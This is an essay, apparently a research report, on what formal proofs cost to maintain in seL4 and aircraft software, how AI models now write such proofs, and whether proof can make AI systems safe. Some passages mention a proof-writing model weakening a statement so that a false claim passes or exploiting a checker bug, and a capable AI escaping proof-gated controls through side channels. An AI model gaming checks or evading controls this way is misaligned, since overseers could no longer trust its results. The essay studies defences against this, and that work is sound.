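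The team does not seem to have published how many person-years this work took, and elapsed time is a poor guide because funding was often short. Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size gives a rough estimate. If the specification grew by 15% along with the code, total effort would rise by about 32% (1.15² ≈ 1.32), adding about 3.5 person-years to the 11 spent on the original proof. This estimate covers only one processor and excludes repairs to old proofs, so the real figure could easily be higher.

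### Why the price is hard to quote

Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that predicting the cost of re-proof was "a bit of a black art". Many cases were easy to estimate, he wrote, but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof. This had not happened often, partly because the team chose changes that suited the kernel's design. He called the work significant but sustainable.

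Klein also said that a request for a verified feature or port the team has not already planned must come with enough funding, though the price may be lower if the work is interesting as research. The team also tries out features without verifying them, and some stay on an experimental branch for a long time.

A supplier that builds on seL4 and needs an unplanned feature has to pay for the proof, wait and hope that someone else pays for it, or fly code that the proof does not cover. An aircraft programme with a fixed budget and delivery date may find all three unattractive. Klein and Kolanski call continued maintenance "commercially viable", but they have a stake in that claim because their company, Proofcraft, sells this service.

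### Upgrading the tools

Proofs can also break when the software has not changed. A new version of Isabelle may rename a fact, change a library or simplify a formula differently, and any script that relied on the old behavior then stops working. According to a May 2015 copy of the repository, Klein (2015), *retire old obsolete ADT refinement phrasing*, the team updated the proofs of the abstract invariants for Isabelle2015 on 19 April and those of the first refinement step on 12 May. The work was therefore spread over at least three weeks, though the dates do not show how many people did it.

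Supporting a new compiler version can also take work. When the seL4 developers added support for GCC 14, they had to fix a problem with one system call that GCC 14.2 compiled incorrectly on RISC-V. The tools that compare seL4's object code with its source need maintenance too. In the seL4 Summit (2025) abstracts, Nick Spinale describes engineering work funded by the seL4 Foundation to maintain and extend these tools. Without such work, evidence can lapse, as seL4's timing analysis did after its tool lost its maintainers.

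An aircraft supplier can avoid some of this work, and the cost of qualifying new versions, by keeping its old tools and the obsolete computers that run them.

### Methods that reduce the damage

A contract protects callers from changes inside a function, but not from changes to the contract itself. Pelevina (2014), in *Realization and Extension of Abstract Operation Contracts for Program Logic*, addresses this problem in KeY, a proof tool for Java. KeY normally analyzes a program using the contracts of the functions the program calls. Pelevina's version uses placeholders instead, inserts the actual conditions only at the end, and saves the part of the proof that does not depend on them.

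For *send*, the saved part would show that 100 times the upper limit must be at most 2,047. When the limit changes from 20 to 25, the tool only has to compare 2,500 with 2,047. Reusing the saved part helps most when a person had to guide that part of the proof, for example with a loop. Pelevina tested the method on small examples, including five successive versions of an account program, so it is unclear how well it would work on a large avionics system.

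The seL4 team uses several other methods to limit the proof work a change creates, some of them simple. For example, if a type can hold only 7-bit numbers, nobody has to prove that its values stay below 128. If a proof script refers to a collection of facts about sizes rather than one particular fact, it is more likely to keep working when a size changes.

Stable interfaces between layers can save more proof work. The security proofs rest on the abstract specification, so many optimisations of the C code don't affect them. Changes to the specification itself still can, and Klein and Kolanski give mixed-criticality features and multicore support as examples.

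Another method separates the proofs that depend on the processor from those that do not. Each shared proof relies on explicit assumptions about the processor, and a shorter proof for each processor family shows that those assumptions hold. In an example from seL4's *Architecture Split*, the shared proof assumes that one step in clearing memory has no effect in the specification. The original proof could not be shared because it relied on the processor's own definition of that step.

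Brecknell's *Adapting to demand* (2020) reports that this let the processor families share many proofs about invariants. But a computer still has to check the shared proofs for each family, and Brecknell thought it impossible to handle mixed-criticality or multicore support this way, as configuration options. Applying the method to the existing proofs also takes years. The team had finished the invariants by 2024 but was still separating the refinement proofs in July 2025.

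Almost all the processor-specific proofs are about address translation, and simpler hardware can make them easier. RISC-V's translation tables are so regular that one short recursive function can describe how the processor searches them. Klein and Kolanski report that this made the proof much faster to complete. Brecknell hoped to use the same approach for x86 and Arm.

Redesigning a change is sometimes better than repairing the proofs it breaks. Rob Sison and colleagues are working to prove that seL4 can stop programs from leaking information through timing. Their first approach broke many of the existing correctness proofs. In the abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026), Sison reports that a "crucial rethink" eliminated the main cause of the breakages, but does not give their number before and after.

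Researchers have also built tools that repair proofs automatically. To use PUMPKIN PATCH, a tool for the proof assistant Rocq, an engineer first repairs one broken proof by hand. The tool then compares the old and new versions and searches for a patch that will also repair other proofs broken by the same change. In 2021, Klein and Kolanski considered such tools first steps, with much more to do.

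A repair tool might be able to fix the script for *show*, where the conclusion is still true. The conclusion for *send* is now false, and no repair tool can prove a false statement, so an engineer has to change the program or its specification.

### What a maintained proof saves

Ordinary software changes constantly because people find bugs in it. Klein wrote in 2015 that the verified part of seL4 did not change for this reason. The team still changed the code to add features, simplify it or make it faster, but not to correct departures from its specification. That saves the cost of diagnosing a fault, fixing it and releasing a new version, which may also need approval if the software runs in an aircraft. The seL4 team has not estimated this saving.

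Proofs can also reveal errors in new code before people rely on it. Version 16.0.0 fixed several problems that the MCS proofs had found, according to its release notes. The same release fixed a critical security hole that had been in the kernel since version 13.0.0. The hole allowed a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it, working together, to run their own code with the kernel's full privileges. It affected only a configuration for x86 processors that has no proof.

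Version 17.0.0 fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them. This pattern suggests that the proofs work where they apply, but it is partly a result of the team deliberately auditing the unproved code.

For aircraft software, a failed proof can also help with the change impact analysis. In the elevator example, the failure immediately shows that *send* is affected, although a list of edited files would not include it. Tests would find the problem only if one of them sent a command above 20.47 degrees, and nobody would have had a reason to include such a command in the old tests. The engineer still has to check separately for effects on timing and for assumptions that nobody wrote down.

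## Which costs fall when AI writes the proofs?

AI models can now write entire proofs, some of them millions of lines long. The proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, so using AI for such work could save a lot of money. But an aircraft supplier also pays for specifications, hardware models, tests and approval, and AI does much less to reduce those costs.

### How a model and a checker share the work

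Proof assistants suit AI because each has a small program, the checker, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An AI system typically works in a loop:

1. A person, or a tool that the person trusts, fixes the statement.
2. The model writes a proof and submits it to the checker.
3. If a step does not follow, the checker rejects the proof and shows where it failed.
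4. The model revises the proof and tries again.

Models make mistakes, such as citing a fact that does not exist. In this loop a mistake wastes computing time, but it can't make a false statement pass unless the checker has a bug. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and has a 5% chance of success. The model then needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $40. At $250,000 per person-year, an engineer who needs half a day costs about $570, so the model is cheaper unless its success rate falls below about 0.35%.

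If the statement is false, every attempt to prove it will fail. For example, the function *send* cannot transmit an elevator command of 25 degrees. A model trying to prove that it can would keep spending money until it found the counterexample or someone stopped it. The model could also change the statement by adding a precondition that the command is at most 20 degrees. The proof would then pass, but the error would remain.

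The developer therefore has to prevent the model from changing the statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that users of the proof assistant Lean increasingly validate new proofs with comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes the intended statement. Keles also mentions the worry that a model could exploit a bug in the checker. Lean users can run several independently written checkers, and slides from the Lean project (Lean, 2026) point out that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch.

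### The Anthropic and Theorem project

The largest published example of AI writing proofs about software started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library of reusable code and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Anthropic's model Claude to turn these tests into proofs.

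Claude proved that the compiled programs for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Keles puts the figure at a billion, perhaps counting discarded attempts. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 12,000 person-years. That figure overstates the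 labor saved, because people would have looked for much shorter proofs, and because these proofs establish the absence of crashes, a far weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It wrote patches, so some of the proofs apply to the corrected code, not the version people were already using. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for targets where Claude found no proof.

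The guarantee has several limits:

- It does not show that the libraries compute the right answers. A library that ignored its input and returned zero could pass.
- It covers only the chosen entry points, so a program that uses a library differently could still crash.
- It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the things it leaves out.
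- It sets no bound on execution time that a flight computer could use.

In two smaller exercises, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. The proof can't show that the description itself is correct, so the developers compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

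For aerospace, proving the absence of crashes is the least novel part of this work, because Astrée could already do that for large flight control programs. The libraries, however, are ordinary programs that nobody wrote for such an analyser. The proofs are also about object code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. A supplier that could prove its own object code this way might avoid some of the work of matching machine instructions to source code.

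### Other proofs from 2026

The security companies Zellic and V12 applied a similar approach to x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean model of x86 programs running under Linux and a proof that covers a complete run of one such program. The companies began the project in mid-September, used AI models with expert guidance, and published their first results on 30 October.

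The x86 program is much harder to verify because it uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before reaching the programmer's own code, the program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a RISC-V program with the simpler library that Anthropic used. One start-up routine, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions in the x86 version and 14 in the RISC-V version.

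The library chooses the version of this routine to suit the processor, so the proof assumes the exact processor in the team's development machine. The library could choose different code on another x86 chip, so replacing a processor can still invalidate a proof that AI helped to write. The proof also allows the program to crash during start-up, though it restricts what the program can do in that case. These limits are reasonable for an early result.

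The clearest evidence that long proofs now need little human labour comes from mathematics. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to prove a recent theorem of financial mathematics in Isabelle. Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines in three weeks, while Traytel, who describes himself as "quite clueless" about the subject, mostly encouraged it to continue. His subscription plan cost $100 a month when Anthropic introduced it in 2025, although subscription prices may not reflect the full cost of computing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own.

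Published comparisons with human effort on software vary widely:

- The slides from Lean describe the verification of a borrow checker, the part of a compiler that prevents programs from misusing references to data. It took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs while people devised the new strategies.
- Theorem says that its translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq to Lean took about 2 person-days of human effort, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The company calls this a 350-fold speed-up.
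- A proof about a payment system took 4 person-weeks in July 2025. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that AI agents could now do more than 95% of it.

The gains range from about fourfold to 350-fold, and each relies on an estimate of what people would have needed without AI or would now save with it. Theorem also sells this kind of work. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a project that needs new ideas, because the translation exercise started from existing textbook proofs.

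None of these projects produced evidence for an aircraft's certification. An older experiment came closer to aerospace software. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than today's models, to turn written requirements for nine Lockheed Martin systems into properties that the model checker ESBMC then checked.

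### The argument over specifications

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes the optimistic case in *Prediction* (December 2025). He argues that, for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He expects AI to make the proofs cheaper than the bugs, because a checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. He accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but considers this "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand.

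The seL4 project partly supports him, because its specification took much less work than its proof. However, the proof also exposed many mistakes in the specification. A model can expose such mistakes too, but a person still has to decide whether to change the code or the specification.

Critics reply that AI can get a specification wrong without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

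A requirement for *limit* could fail in the same way. If a model wrote a precondition requiring *r* to be both above 20 and below −20, every postcondition would pass, including a wrong one.

Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements compiled in Lean but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a separate benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. When asked to model one program, Claude largely reproduced the specification from a paper about the algorithm the program was meant to implement.

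Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in specifications and models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The successful projects still support it, because they mostly avoided writing new specifications. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing fuzz tests, and zlib already had a published standard. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes deriving the specification for a translation automatically from the original source, since a correct translation must mean the same thing. The same idea could work when a supplier optimises a flight program or moves it to another language, but it would not help with a new function.

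Aircraft makers are in a better position here than most software companies, because DO-178C already requires them to write and review low-level requirements. But where Airbus uses unit proof, tools already do most of the proving, so AI would save less. The savings should be largest for handwritten proofs about whole kernels, where people had to find the invariants themselves.

### What happens to each cost

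| Cost | Likely change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | Falls sharply | The checker catches the model's mistakes |
| Re-proof after a code change | Falls sharply | A model can repair the proof, if the statement is still true |
| Port to a new processor | Falls in part | Facts about the new chip still have to come from somewhere |
| Hardware models | Falls in part | A model can draft them, but not confirm that a chip follows them |
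| Specification | Falls in part | Drafting gets cheaper, but deciding what the software should do does not |
| Review | Probably rises | People have more formal statements to read |
| Tool qualification | Changes little | The checker needs it even if the AI model does not |
| Tests on the target computer | Changes little | A proof does not exercise the hardware |
| Regulator acceptance | Probably rises at first | The first applicants have to explain an unfamiliar method |

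AI should help most with re-proof when a change breaks many proofs whose conclusions still hold. It could eliminate most of the 100 days of editing in the earlier 200-function example. Someone would still have to deal with functions like *send*, where the change has created a real error.

When software moves to a new processor, AI could rewrite the proofs affected by different instructions or address translation. This might considerably reduce the person-years needed for a port like seL4's to 64-bit Arm. Zellic's project does not test this directly, because it models ordinary programs, whereas a kernel also controls memory protection. AI also cannot reliably infer an undocumented cache from the manual, so engineers have to measure it on the chip or persuade the manufacturer to disclose it.

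Leip argues that much of the remaining review is affordable. Several programs can share the cost of validating one processor model, and the statements about each program are much shorter than the proofs. Keles is less optimistic, because the models of the processor and of Linux are large and any mistake in them can undermine a proof. He also estimates that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. The small community that used to check such work cannot review all of it.

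Whether an AI model needs tool qualification depends on what it is used for. A model that writes proofs should not need it if a qualified checker examines every proof, and a small checker may be easier to qualify than a large automatic prover. But if a supplier used AI in place of human review to judge whether a formal statement matches a written requirement, no checker could confirm its answer, so qualifying the AI would be much harder.

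### The worked example with cheaper proofs

In the earlier invented example, a level A component with 40 functions cost $200,000 to specify, prove and keep proved. Suppose AI cuts the cost of proving the component and keeping it proved by 90%, with the price of computing included. The table leaves out the value of preventing accidents, which nobody can measure well.

| | Proofs by people | Proofs by AI | AI also halves testing costs |
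|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Proving | $80,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Maintaining the proof | $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Testing replaced | $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Net benefit of proof | −$80,000 | $46,000 | −$14,000 |

When AI writes the proofs, the savings on testing alone cover the cost of proof, and specification makes up 81% of that cost. This advantage disappears if AI also makes tests cheaper, which it may well do, since models can write test programs too. For the level D maintenance software, where proof replaces no required tests, using it would still lose about $71,500.

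The effect is smaller after a processor replacement. The supplier using unit proofs needed 66 days, 60 of them for integration tests, timing and partitioning. Even if AI eliminated the other 6 days, it would save only 9%.

### Very long proofs

A 600,000-line proof would once have been a maintenance burden in itself. If a model can write a new proof after each change, nobody has to understand the old one. The research company zkSecurity makes this point about a short Lean proof written only to pass the checker, and suggests that reading such proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

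Proof length still matters because a computer has to check the whole proof, which already takes hours for seL4. Regenerating proofs also costs money at every release, although a model can usually reuse the parts that a change does not affect. The definitions in the final statement matter more, because people have to read them however long the proof is.

A bigger risk is that the model cannot repair a proof after a change. Engineers who wrote a proof know why each invariant is there, but those who inherit a machine-written one may have to reconstruct that reasoning from hundreds of thousands of lines, possibly close to a delivery date. They could reduce this risk by asking the model to keep a short, readable list of the main invariants, which would also help with change impact analysis.

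To keep an old proof valid, a supplier needs the statement, the proof, the object code and a working copy of the checker, but not the AI model that wrote the proof. This helps because aerospace products last for decades, and AI companies replace their models far more often.

### Funders, suppliers and regulators

DARPA was already trying to reduce these costs before AI could write such long proofs. Its PROVERS programme funds tools that let ordinary software engineers produce and maintain proofs as part of their normal work, partly to reduce the labour of repairing proofs. Collins Aerospace leads a team that includes Proofcraft and Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers help develop Verus, a proof tool for the programming language Rust. Collins has a commercial interest in the result, and savings on a research programme would not show what a certified product costs.

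*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* advises funders to favor small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. A partitioning kernel that several aircraft share fits that description well. Its specification is also relatively stable, so the supplier can spread the cost of specification, which AI reduces least, over many products.

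Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published a position on proofs written by AI. Their work on AI has mostly concerned machine learning inside aircraft systems, which raises different problems. In principle, the author of a proof should not matter if a qualified checker accepts it and people have reviewed the statement it proves and its assumptions. But EASA can treat a change as major because the method is unfamiliar, so the first supplier to submit such proofs would probably pay more for approval than later ones.

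## Do these costs count against proposals to prove AI systems safe?

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems themselves are safe. Critics reply that engineers have used proof for decades and still apply it mostly to small, well-understood parts of a system. Much of this argument concerns guaranteed safe AI, a proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

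- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including how uncertain that description is.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Suppose an AI system can move an aircraft's elevator by up to 20 degrees either way. In the world model, the pitch (the angle of the nose) changes each second by a tenth of the elevator command, plus or minus up to 1 degree for gusts. The specification is that the pitch stays between −15 and 15 degrees. If the pitch is *p* and the AI system commands *c*, the verifier has to prove that *p* + *c*/10 always lies between −14 and 14, which leaves 1 degree for the gust. An AI system that could command 20 degrees at a pitch of 13 would fail, because the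 pitch could reach 13 + 2 + 1 = 16.

A realistic world model would include probabilities. The verifier would then prove that the chance of an unsafe outcome is below some small limit in every version of the world that the model allows.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and call proof the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They want hardware that won't run an AI program without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that need such proofs to operate. They argue that however intelligent a system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

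### The argument from engineering

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that people who hope to prove AI systems safe ignore what engineers already know about proof. Dickson's essay and the costs of proof in aerospace together support an argument with four premises.

The first premise is that engineers reserve proof for small components. Advocates agree that this has been true so far. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* says that proof has been too costly "outside the simplest or most critical subsystems". AI models are far larger than anything in an aircraft that engineers have proved correct. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a very small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than proof tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis,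 a widely used software testing library, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

The second is that proofs cover programs and designs, not physical outcomes. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to search every state of part of the landing system's design for errors. (Dickson describes this as a check on software, though PropCheck analyzes digital circuits.) The result did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

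The third premise is that proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one the proof describes, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A user has no way to check this for a chatbot that runs in a distant data center. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

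Computer arithmetic is a more ordinary hardware problem. Hatfield-Dodds warns against treating floating-point numbers as exact. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself before adding 1 gives 1. Processors can add the same numbers in different orders, so a model can give slightly different outputs on different chips.

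The final premise is that a proof needs renewing when the system changes. Certified aircraft software often stays the same for years because each change has to be verified and approved. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model may share no parameters with the old one.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Collision avoidance is the closest test of these premises, because researchers have proved properties of neural networks designed to give advice to aircraft. A neural network consists of simple units that each multiply their inputs by numbers set during training, called weights, and add up the results.

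ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports no conflict. An early version needed a table of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then built a proof tool, Reluplex, to check the networks.

Each network had 300 units that output zero whenever their total was negative. Every unit could therefore be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex avoided most of these by splitting a unit into two cases only when necessary. The team proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found inputs that violated some properties, and the tool ran out of time on other properties.

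These properties covered the networks' advice but not the resulting flight. Bak and Tran (2022) combined the same prototype networks with a model of how two aircraft move. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found cases in which the aircraft collided. This supports Dickson's second premise, since a network can pass many separate checks and still fail at its purpose. It also shows that a simple world model can reveal failures that those checks miss.

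Newer tools can analyze image classifiers with millions of weights. They mostly prove that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer, which is much weaker than proving the answer is right. Progress on language models has been slower. *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 project by Gross and colleagues, proved properties of toy versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The computation required grew almost with the cube of the model's width, so a model ten times as wide would need nearly 1,000 times as much. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by the writer of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, treats this as roughly a negative result and calls proofs about the learned component itself a "nonstarter".

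After retraining a network, the developer has to check every property again. In ordinary software, contracts limit the effects of a change, but in a network nearly every weight can affect every output, and training may change all the weights at once. If a property fails, there is no faulty line to correct, so the developer usually retrains the network and repeats the checks.

European regulators currently avoid part of this problem by excluding systems that learn in flight. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, followed in November 2025 by a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, covers models whose weights stay frozen from approval onward. Retraining a network therefore changes an approved design. EASA's existing guidance on software changes makes an exception for parameters that stay within a range the supplier has already verified, but new weights would rarely qualify,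 because nobody verifies a network for every possible combination of weights.

EASA and Collins Aerospace have also worked on how proof could help meet some of EASA's objectives for learned components. These include stability, which means that small disturbances to the input do not cause large changes in the output. Their industrial example was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last, a far less critical task than moving an elevator.

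### What cheap proofs change

Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments under the essay that people can already prove systems secure, but usually attempt it only when the stakes are high because the work is so laborious. Omohundro argued that AI would soon make such proofs quick and cheap, citing experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

That forecast was right. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries show that the labor of writing proofs no longer limits them to small programs, so the economic part of the first premise is now much weaker. The aerospace record before 2025 is poor evidence of how much software people will formally verify from now on.

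But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving, and argued that modelling and specification are harder. Mike Dodds makes a similar distinction in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025): "Some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found the same weakness in machine-written specifications as Tolmach and Klaus did.

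Reducing the cost of writing proofs also does little to help verify a trained network. A programmer usually has reasons for expecting a program to work, and a proof can follow those reasons. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how a large network produces its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be much easier to verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

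Omohundro also disputes the premise about physical outcomes. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday events, and engineers have reliable models of many materials and machines. A proof also doesn't require simulating every possible future. Omohundro's example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. Without friction, its energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, where *v* is its speed and *x* its distance from the resting point. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight bounces.

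This answer works well for springs and much of engineering, but poorly for biology, where nobody has an equation that captures what "harmless" means. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and Dickson notes that a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likens demanding proof that synthesized DNA is safe to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

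One commenter called the DNA objection a straw man, because the proposals involve checking narrower questions. It would be reasonable to try to prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues want to bound the risk of harmful applications, and checking against a list can't do that for a virus nobody has seen before.

### Proving a gatekeeper instead

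A more modest proposal leaves the AI model unproved and puts a small, proved program between it and the world. In the elevator example, this gatekeeper would read the pitch *p* and the requested command *c*, and forward the command only if *p* + *c*/10 is between −14 and 14. Otherwise it would substitute a command that meets this condition.

The proof has two steps. First, a permitted command always exists while the pitch is within its limits. Even at 15 degrees, a command of −20 brings *p* + *c*/10 down to 13, and at −15 degrees a command of 20 brings it up to −13. Second, after any permitted command, a gust of up to 1 degree leaves the pitch within its limits. The pitch therefore stays within its limits for as long as the world model holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI model chooses its requests, so it applies however many parameters the model has and however often its developer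 retrains it.

| Premise | If the AI model itself is proved | If only a gatekeeper is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Proof suits small components | Still a serious obstacle | Mostly answered |
| Proofs do not cover physical outcomes | Applies | Applies, because the gatekeeper relies on a world model |
| Proofs rest on the hardware | Applies to all the chips that run the model | Applies to the gatekeeper's computer, sensors and controls |
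| Changes require new proofs | Applies whenever the model changes | Answered for retraining, but not for changes to the aircraft |

The second row is the hardest to answer. If a gust changes the pitch by 3 degrees, the aircraft can reach 17 degrees even if the gatekeeper works perfectly. If a faulty sensor reports 5 degrees when the pitch is really 13, the gatekeeper will allow a command of 20. Hatfield-Dodds makes the general point that using a world model to solve the safety problem has just "moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

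In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favor guarding AI components with simpler, conventionally assured ones, but they note that some guards may need AI themselves. An aircraft can measure its pitch with an ordinary instrument, whereas a guard for a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles and may need machine learning to do so, in which case it contains the same kind of component it was meant to guard against.

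The approach works better when a computer can completely check the AI system's output. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026), in *Certificates in AI*, describe systems that return a certificate with each result, so that a checker can confirm it without trusting the system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* proposes a similar rule, under which powerful AI systems could affect the world only by supplying code with a proof that it meets a human specification. The essay limits this rule mainly to self-contained calculations. It also warns that an extremely capable system could probably escape through a side channel (a physical effect, such as timing, that the proof leaves out). It therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defense.

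For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the evidence is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring actions as they happen is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one experiment it describes, agents used software tools to carry out transactions, and intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead them to complete the task safely.

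### Proving the surrounding infrastructure

Research on guaranteed safe AI has moved somewhat toward targets that resemble aircraft software. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now lists secure software, secure hardware and critical physical infrastructure as the areas where AI could help build high-assurance systems. Omohundro's comments also focus on infrastructure, including hardware that could limit how much computing an AI system uses or prevent it from copying itself.

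One of ARIA's projects, Keystone, aims to prove properties of the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that one customer's queries must stay isolated from another's even when both run on the same graphics processor. This isolation resembles partitioning in an aircraft computer, and its specification is short compared with any definition of safe behavior. The proofs would not show that the model's answers are harmless. They would also still depend on the processor, which data centers replace far more often than airlines replace flight computers.
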